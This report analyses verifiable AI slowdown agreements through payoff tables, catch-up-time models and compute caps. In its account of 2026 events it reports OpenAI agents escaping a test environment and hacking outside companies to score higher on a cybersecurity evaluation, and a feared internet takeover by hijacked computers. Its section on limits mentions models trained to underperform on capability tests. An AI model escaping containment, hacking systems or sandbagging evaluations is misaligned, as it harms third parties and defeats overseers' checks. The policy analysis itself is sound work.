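# Verifiable slowdown agreements between leading and trailing AI developers: terms, monitoring and defection

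## What a mutual slowdown is and why AI developers are discussing one

A mutual slowdown is an agreement in which two or more AI developers each slow the growth of their models' capabilities, on condition that the others do the same. A developer may be a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a national programme. If the parties stop that growth altogether for a time, the agreement is a pause. Usually one party (the leader) has the more capable models and the other (the trailing developer) is some way behind. The agreement is verifiable if each party can check for itself that the others are keeping to it.

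The condition separates a mutual slowdown from similar measures. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops without asking anything of its rivals. OpenAI did this in 2026, when its own AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The breach forced the company to pause model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a release delay, a developer withholds a model from the public but can still use it internally, even to build the next one. The US government made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such a delay can reduce misuse, but it does not by itself slow research.

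Regulation differs in another way, because a government can impose a limit on every developer without their consent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for such a law, which would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Within one country, a law like this could replace an agreement between companies. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so a limit on both has to begin with an agreement, which each would then enforce at home.

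Proposals also differ in how much they would slow AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep using current, safe applications. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a milder approach. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he writes. Companies would instead take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A slowdown is harder to check than a halt, because any large new training run would breach a halt, while a slowdown requires inspectors to tell permitted progress from progress that is too fast.

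### Compute, and why outsiders can check it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means making or improving a model by repeatedly adjusting it using large amounts of data. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

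AI-automated research means using models to build their successors, for example by writing code and running experiments. Axios reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of models builds the next one faster than people could. This matters for the design of a slowdown because a developer can now use inference for research as well as for serving customers. A party could comply with a cap on training runs and still gain capability by having its finished models work on better methods.

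Besides compute, developers need skilled researchers, data and good algorithms, but an outsider has no practical way to count ideas, and a researcher can pass one to someone across the world in a conversation. Chips are easier to track because they are physical goods, a small number of firms make the most advanced ones, sales leave records, and a large cluster needs a building, a power supply and cooling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, Samsung and ASML among the main suppliers, which are in the United States and a few allied countries.

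Compute also affects the inputs that nobody can count. Better algorithms come largely from experiments, and experiments use chips, so Anthropic described compute as multiplying algorithmic progress and not simply interchangeable with it. If that is right, limiting chips also partly limits algorithmic progress. But counting chips doesn't show how developers use them, because much the same hardware can train a new model or serve customers with an old one.

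### Two pairings, two kinds of gap

The first pairing is two companies under one government, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They answer to the same courts, they can hire the same auditors, and a regulator could inspect both. Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

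The United States and China form the other pairing. They have no common court or regulator, both governments connect AI with military strength, and neither can inspect the other's data centres without permission. The gap in compute is also very large, although its size depends on what one counts:

| What is compared | Estimate | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of computing power against Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Both firms keep to their product roadmaps |
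| Compute available to the US against China's AI sector | About 11 to 1 | The US tightens its restrictions on Chinese access |
| Capability of the best US models against the best Chinese ones | US ahead by at least "several months" | Observers can compare models reliably |

All of these come from Anthropic, which published them in May 2026 and drew the compute figures from outside analyses. The company competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it is an interested party. The figures also measure different things. The Huawei comparison, a ratio of 25 to 1 in 2026, covers one year's production by one manufacturer on each side. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would widen the gap. It also leaves out the American chips that Chinese laboratories already hold or can access through loopholes, which would narrow it. The 11 to 1 estimate covers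 access to compute more broadly, but it applies only if Washington closes some of those loopholes.

A chip gap of that size has so far produced a capability gap of only months. Anthropic attributes the small capability gap to the talent of Chinese researchers, evasion of export controls, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a form of diffusion, in which a trailing developer progresses by learning from the leader's work. Anthropic thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both evasion and distillation. In July, however, Axios reported worry in the industry that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were catching up.

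The chips available to two American companies are harder to compare than those available to the United States and China. The companies rent some chips and own others, and they use different suppliers, so a fair comparison requires seeing each firm's contracts and converting its chips into H100-equivalents. Capability is also harder to rank, because one new release can change the order. The company that trails at signing may lead a few months later, which gives both signatories some reason to want terms they could accept from either position. The United States and China are less likely to trade places so quickly while the difference in chips lasts.

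Berkowitz quoted Amodei's warning that the US lead over China limits how far companies in democracies can slow. If they slowed more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of several months may not cover a delay that long. Either the lead has to grow, Chinese developers have to slow too, or the companies have to settle for less time.

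### Why neither side wants to stop alone

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a leading and a trailing developer each choose between slowing and racing, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Trailing developer slows | Trailing developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | Leader 8, trailing developer 6 | Leader 1, trailing developer 8 |
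| **Leader races** | Leader 9, trailing developer 1 | Leader 4, trailing developer 3 |

Both developers prefer a mutual slowdown to a race. The leader scores 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race, while the trailing developer scores 6 and 3. But the leader scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if the rival slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival races. The same holds for the trailing developer, so if each decides alone, both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term to describe the AI companies' position in the summer of 2026.

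The leader's worst outcome is to slow down alone. It loses revenue for a while, which it might earn back, but it may also lose its lead for good. Once the trailing developer has caught up, it has equally good models to help with its own research, and the former leader has no head start to rebuild from. How soon this happens depends on the catch-up time, the number of months the trailing developer needs to draw level if the leader stops. That time may be long if the trailing developer has little compute, but diffusion shortens it.

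Verification changes what a party can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose one side secretly continued capability research, and the other discovered this early enough to resume its own work before the secret advance became decisive. Cheating would then lead to the race in the bottom right corner, with scores of 4 and 3, instead of to a 9 or an 8, so both parties would do better by keeping the agreement. Late discovery would leave the complying side worse off, particularly if it were the leader, which would return to the race with part of its lead gone and a score below 4.

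The dilemma may be milder than the table suggests. A leader that thinks racing alone is dangerous might score that outcome 7 instead of 9. It would then not want to cheat a partner that had slowed, and would need only assurance that the partner really had. The developers' public statements fit either set of scores. Nolan reported that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A developer would ask for this whether it feared being cheated or knew it might be tempted to cheat.

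### From the July statement to the December pledges

Three announcements brought a mutual slowdown into public discussion. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June the company became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios described all three in its account of how industry opinion changed.

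A week later, employees of the main laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central claim is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (Reece, 2026). A copy captured on 28 July lists 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named (akrolsmir, 2026), and Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

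In a 4 September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on AI safety called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had pursued a goal in ways nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down. Amodei argued that this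 objection was sound in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that researchers could study the models of 2026 for the faults seen in the incident. Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

The endorsements came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". He had stayed out of earlier calls of this kind. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Berkowitz, who described this sequence, noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant and that nobody in China seemed to be making similar statements. David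 Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, promoted the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

Trump did not take up the call. When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September, the Chinese president urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments did agree on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. On 29 September, technology executives met Trump at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on auditing and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,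 interpreted the accord as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. On 2 October, The Star ran an article headlined *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

That position had softened a little by the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, though Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. An agreement about military decisions also does not limit how fast either country improves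 its models.

Amodei rejected a pause more firmly in a sequel published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. Amodei still wanted developers to slow down, and proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic took some first steps voluntarily.

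As of 8 December 2026, no public agreement obliges any of these companies, or either government, to slow down. The closest thing to a timetable is a promise the accord's six signatories made in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal safety standards in place by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and now share data with each other on how fast their models are improving. They still disagree on how to measure that speed and on when to slow down (Euronews, 2026, *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?*).

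## Working out whether each side gains and how long the leader can wait

Before agreeing to a pause, each side has to compare four outcomes: both pause, both race, it advances alone, or it waits while the other advances. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, values each outcome by survival, control (the strategic power that comes from having the most capable AI) and cost. He multiplies what a country would get if no catastrophe happened by the chance that none does, then subtracts the cost of developing AI or of waiting.

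In the main example, survival is worth 1 and full control adds 4. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Worth if it does | Cost | Value |
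|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These values produce a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), but if both advance, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused. A pause that holds therefore gives each side 1.5 more, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither side would spend more than that 1.5 on monitoring the other.

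An equal split of control is a strange assumption for a leader and a trailing developer. If the leader would instead get 60% of control, the same formula gives these values:

| Outcome | Leader | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| It advances alone | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Both race | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both sides still gain from a joint pause, the leader by 1.62 and the trailing developer by 1.38. If one side broke the pause while the other kept it, the trailing developer would gain an extra 1.06 from cheating but the leader only 0.34, because a pause preserves a split of control that favours the leader.

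The trailing developer may therefore want something in return for signing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

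### When a party would rather comply

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. Suppose a lone advance carried a 35% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, with every other input in the first table unchanged. Advancing alone would then be worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, so a country that was sure its rival would pause would want to pause too. If it expected its rival to advance, it would still race, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting would now be worth 0.45.

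Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit instead if he doubts that the other will cooperate. An agreement in a stag hunt only has to convince each side that the other is complying.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the US policy research organisation RAND, gives a general condition for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. In its model, two equally capable countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. A country's gain from accelerating against a careful rival is the increase in its chance of finishing first, multiplied by the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. The race is a prisoner's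 dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared harm expected from the extra danger, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gets 8 more than the loser and that acceleration raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Acceleration is then worth 2. If the shared cost is 1, each country will accelerate whatever the other does. If the cost is 3, each will be careful as long as the other is.

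*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, states the condition as a threshold for the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that chance passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post was a reply to the argument that no agreement can hold unless the chance is well above 50%, because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The threshold is 50% or higher only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. One commenter replied that some decision-makers might value winning that highly, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

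Unequal capability makes the trailing side harder to satisfy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leading and a trailing state. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner had raced. In their model, if the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good.

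If the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it would join a mutual pause whatever the harm from a catastrophe. The trailing state would keep to the pause only if that harm were above about 3.6. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the trailing state races. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that a moratorium is feasible.

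Researchers also disagree about what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The measure leaves out catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone always loses, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma by construction. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude instead that states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control.

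Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can measure these beliefs, and the two governments may not share them. Negotiators would be safer assuming a prisoner's dilemma, because terms that deter cheating in that game would also hold in a stag hunt.

Cooperation can be easier when countries decide repeatedly whether to race. Abraham and colleagues also modelled this case, assuming that the countries don't know when AGI will arrive. In their model, careful development is easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to come soon. This favours a slowdown that lets companies keep selling their current models over one that cuts off their income. Each country can also threaten to race if the other does, but the threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

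### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

Inspections reveal how far apart the two sides are, and earlier models of technology races suggest that this knowledge can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

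In a model of two teams that each consider losing as bad as a disaster, capability ranges from 0 to 2 and safety from 0 to 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks, but a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Hostility between the teams always raises the danger in this model, and adding competitors usually does.

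The result depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this assumption with a contest in which a better-placed state is more likely to win but can still lose. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory nearly certain. So in most races it is safer for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

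They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the race to launch a satellite, the two countries really were close, and Sputnik's public success in 1957 made the United States speed up.

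By this reasoning, as long as the gap between the United States and China is wide, disclosure is safer between them than between OpenAI and Anthropic, where a single release could change who leads. But neither model includes an agreement. Under a verified pause, a party that learned its rival was close could not cut safety in response without breaking the terms, so exchanging information is most dangerous before any limits apply.

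In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology.

### How long catching up takes

Catch-up time limits how long the leader can pause alone. Gan derives it from two sources of progress. The trailing developer's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, d. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the derivation has three steps:

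1. The gap shrinks by a + dG a month. The first part stays the same, while the second gets smaller as the gap closes.
2. After t months, the remaining gap is (G + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d.
3. Setting this to zero and solving for t gives a catch-up time of ln(1 + dG/a)/d, where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, suppose the trailing developer is 100 points behind and gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that rate it would close the gap in six months, so the raw lead is six months. But once the leader stops, the trailing developer has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so its progress slows. After six months it is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 points a month, and it draws level after 12 months.

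Diffusion supplies 80% of the trailing developer's initial progress in this example, and 81% in the full model, where both sides' compute grows and better models speed up research. A trailing developer that learned nothing from the leader would not slow down in this way, and its catch-up time would be no longer than the raw lead.

Nobody has measured the 81% diffusion share. Gan calculated it as the share that fits a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group estimated that the United States had a raw lead of 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of its progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. With constant speeds,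 a raw lead of four months would need a diffusion share of 94%, and a lead of eight months would need 58%.

Rough estimates of compute suggest that 12 months may be too long. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In it, the trailing developer's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Anthropic estimates that the United States could have 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which would leave China with about 9% of the US amount. If Chinese developers used their chips equally well, their research would run at about 30% of the leader's speed. Gan tested a similar case, with research at 27% of the leader's speed, and found a catch-up time of 9.1 months.

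The leader may have much less time if both companies are in the same country. A trailing developer that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months. It would need less than six months because it now has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

### A leader that slows without stopping

If the leader keeps advancing at a slower speed, v, the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + dG each month. Over time the gap moves towards (v − a)/d, the size at which these balance. If v is at least as large as a, the trailing developer never overtakes. If v is smaller, it overtakes eventually, unless the leader reaches its final goal first. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore has to match only the trailing developer's own research speed, a, because the speed it gains by learning from the leader, dG, falls to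 zero as the gap closes.

Keeping the lead is not enough to keep the time it provides. With the numbers from the 100-point example, the formulas give:

| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap approaches | Catch-up time at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7, the trailing developer's initial speed | 100 points | 12 months |
| 10 | 50 points | 8.2 months |
| 5 | 12 points | 2.9 months |
| 3.4, the speed of its rival's own research | 0, without reaching it | close to 0 |
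| Below 3.4 | The rival overtakes | None |

At 5 points a month, the leader stays ahead indefinitely but has less than three months to react if it later has to stop. If only the leader slows down, it can therefore use up the time it would need for a full pause later, when its models may be more dangerous.

In the full model, the leader keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends only 0.5%, with 25% going to safety research, the trailing developer overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because the trailing developer's own research is so weak in the model. A leader with 11 times its rival's compute would need to spend about 4.5%, the same amount of compute the rival would use for research at full speed.

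### How much risk a pause removes

Gan also simulated the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The simulation starts with models that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with models that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there. Using capable models and training new ones both create risk, and safety research reduces both risks. During a pause, capability research stops but safety research continues.

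| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if each country remains dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from safety research. If the leader paused for 12 months but gave all its compute to customers, it would still face a 71% chance of catastrophe and would also lose its lead. If it instead moved its capability research compute into safety research, the chance would fall to 29%.

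A mutual pause of the same length does only slightly better, with a 27% chance of catastrophe. Its main advantage is that it can last longer. A leader pausing alone has used up its lead by month 12 and must restart or let the other side overtake it. If both countries comply, they can continue pausing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

All of these low figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive intervention. If it cannot, the trailing country resumes after the pause and goes through the same dangerous stage with less safety knowledge, and the 7% becomes 79%. This assumption is demanding because the winner would have to stop or neutralise a rival state's AI programme, which that state would probably resist.

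Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in their model. The more the loser's safety choices affect the overall danger, the less safety both sides choose, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit.

Improving the trailing country's safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the danger from each country lasts until that country finishes, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, assuming the trailing country gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The chance would fall to 62% if the trailing country learned at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 47% if it kept its slower pace but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. An agreement that only stops capability research would not provide this benefit.

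### Which numbers are judgments

The AI Futures Project gave its figures for takeover risk "for the sake of example", in an essay that took its authors less than a week. Gan used them as the targets for a mathematical model and added further assumptions. Only the last row of this table would survive a change in the numbers:

| Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Judgments in the AI Futures Project's scenario | 18 months at full speed; a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, or 40% under strict safety rules; a raw lead of 4 to 8 months; about 12 months to catch up |
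| Gan's own choices | The values of survival and control; the costs; the 10%, 20% and 40% risks in the payoff table; compute that doubles every six months; slower safety research by the trailing country |
| Calculated from those inputs | The 81% diffusion share; every simulated chance of catastrophe |
| Algebra | Diffusion makes catch-up time longer than the raw lead; a leader at least as fast as its rival's own research stays ahead; a shrinking gap shortens catch-up time |

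The algebra also depends on three assumptions: the trailing developer does research at a constant speed, it was keeping pace with the leader before the leader stopped, and diffusion closes the same share of the gap every month. If the trailing developer could copy a finished model, for instance by stealing it, diffusion would not slow as the gap narrowed, and the leader would have less time.

The chance of catastrophe in a race also differs between the payoff table (40%) and the simulation (80%). If the table used 80%, racing would be worth −0.2, so a country whose rival had broken the pause would do better to keep waiting than to race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

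A slower transition weakens the case for short pauses. When Gan doubled the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months, the chance of catastrophe was 87% in a race and 49% with the best pause by the leader alone. Even assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger, a 24-month mutual pause left the chance at 26%, compared with 7% under the 18-month period.

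## Choosing limits that developers with unequal compute can both accept

If both sides expect to gain from slowing down, they must agree on what to limit and how much of it each may keep. A rule that barely affects one side can remove most of the other's advantage. To compare rules, suppose the leader has 900,000 H100-equivalents and the trailing developer has 100,000. These numbers are hypothetical, but their 9 to 1 ratio is close to the 11 to 1 that Anthropic estimated for the United States and China. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the trailing developer's own research runs at a third of the leader's speed.

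### What an agreement can limit

Many proposals start by limiting the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models carry extra duties. A slowdown agreement would forbid runs above its threshold. Such a limit slows the growth of the largest models, and inspectors can look for the big clusters needed to exceed it. It tends to favour the trailing developer, because both sides can reach the same limit. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half an H100's peak speed, the leader could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days and the trailing developer in 23. The leader could use the spare time to run more experiments, but not to train a bigger model.

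A fixed threshold goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Each year, more developers can also afford large runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Keeping the threshold fixed gives inspectors many more runs to watch, but raising it permits more capable models.

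A limit on total chips, or on the electricity that data centres draw, slows everything developers do with their chips, including serving customers. It is the easiest limit to check, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, which excludes a rapid takeoff through software alone. Whether a chip limit helps the leader or the trailing developer depends on how they divide the total.

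Limits on training can also miss its later stages. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds at set tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer at the loss limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and a leader with more chips could do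 more of it. The parties could cap reinforcement learning too, but much of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is hard to tell apart from running models for customers.

To slow AI-automated research, the AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for other uses of compute. Each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In the example, that is 45,000 chips for the leader and 5,000 for the trailing developer, so the leader keeps its 9 to 1 advantage. Auditors would have to see what the chips were doing. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then be paying for work that benefited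 its rivals. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. Otherwise, they could have customers do research for them. The think tank IFP would have developers move resources into uses such as inference and new applications only if automated research passed a threshold of severe risk.

Release dates are much easier to check than research. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that each laboratory delay its next major release by two weeks and lengthen the delay by two weeks after every release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. It argues that Chinese developers would lose less than American ones, because a few weeks is a small part of a gap of several months. That seems doubtful. The rule could easily favour the leader, which could keep using unreleased models in its own research while trailing developers waited longer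 for new models to distil.

A final option is to limit the rate of improvement itself, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This covers progress from any source, but evaluators need access to unreleased models, and a developer might train a model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the same kind of task. Limiting both developers to the same rate of improvement preserves the gap between them, while a shared cap on capability lets the trailing developer catch up.

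### Dividing the compute

To limit chips, the parties could choose equal caps, caps in proportion to what each has now, equal percentage cuts, or a full freeze on capability research. The table sets the leader's present research speed at 100 and assumes that both sides use the same share of their chips for research.

| Rule | Leader's chips | Trailing developer's chips | Leader's research speed | Trailing developer's own research speed |
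|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 33 |
| Equal caps of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 33 | 33 |
| Caps at twice present holdings | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 141 | 47 |
| Both cut by half | 450,000 | 50,000 | 71 | 24 |
| Full freeze on capability research | 900,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal caps, the leader would give up the use of 800,000 chips and the trailing developer would give up none. The two developers' own research would then run at the same speed, and diffusion would close most of the remaining gap. A leader would probably accept this only if it expected to lose its lead anyway. Equal caps are more plausible between two American companies, because their chip holdings may be closer in size and one release can change which company is ahead.

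Proportional caps and percentage cuts both preserve the 9 to 1 compute ratio. Even caps at twice present holdings would start to bind after six months if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, cutting chips by half slows research by only 29%, and halving research speed would take a 75% cut.

An equal cap also gives a developer above the limit a reason to hide chips, whereas proportional caps encourage developers to declare them, because declaring more chips earns a larger quota. Proportional caps might also lead developers to rush to buy chips before the count.

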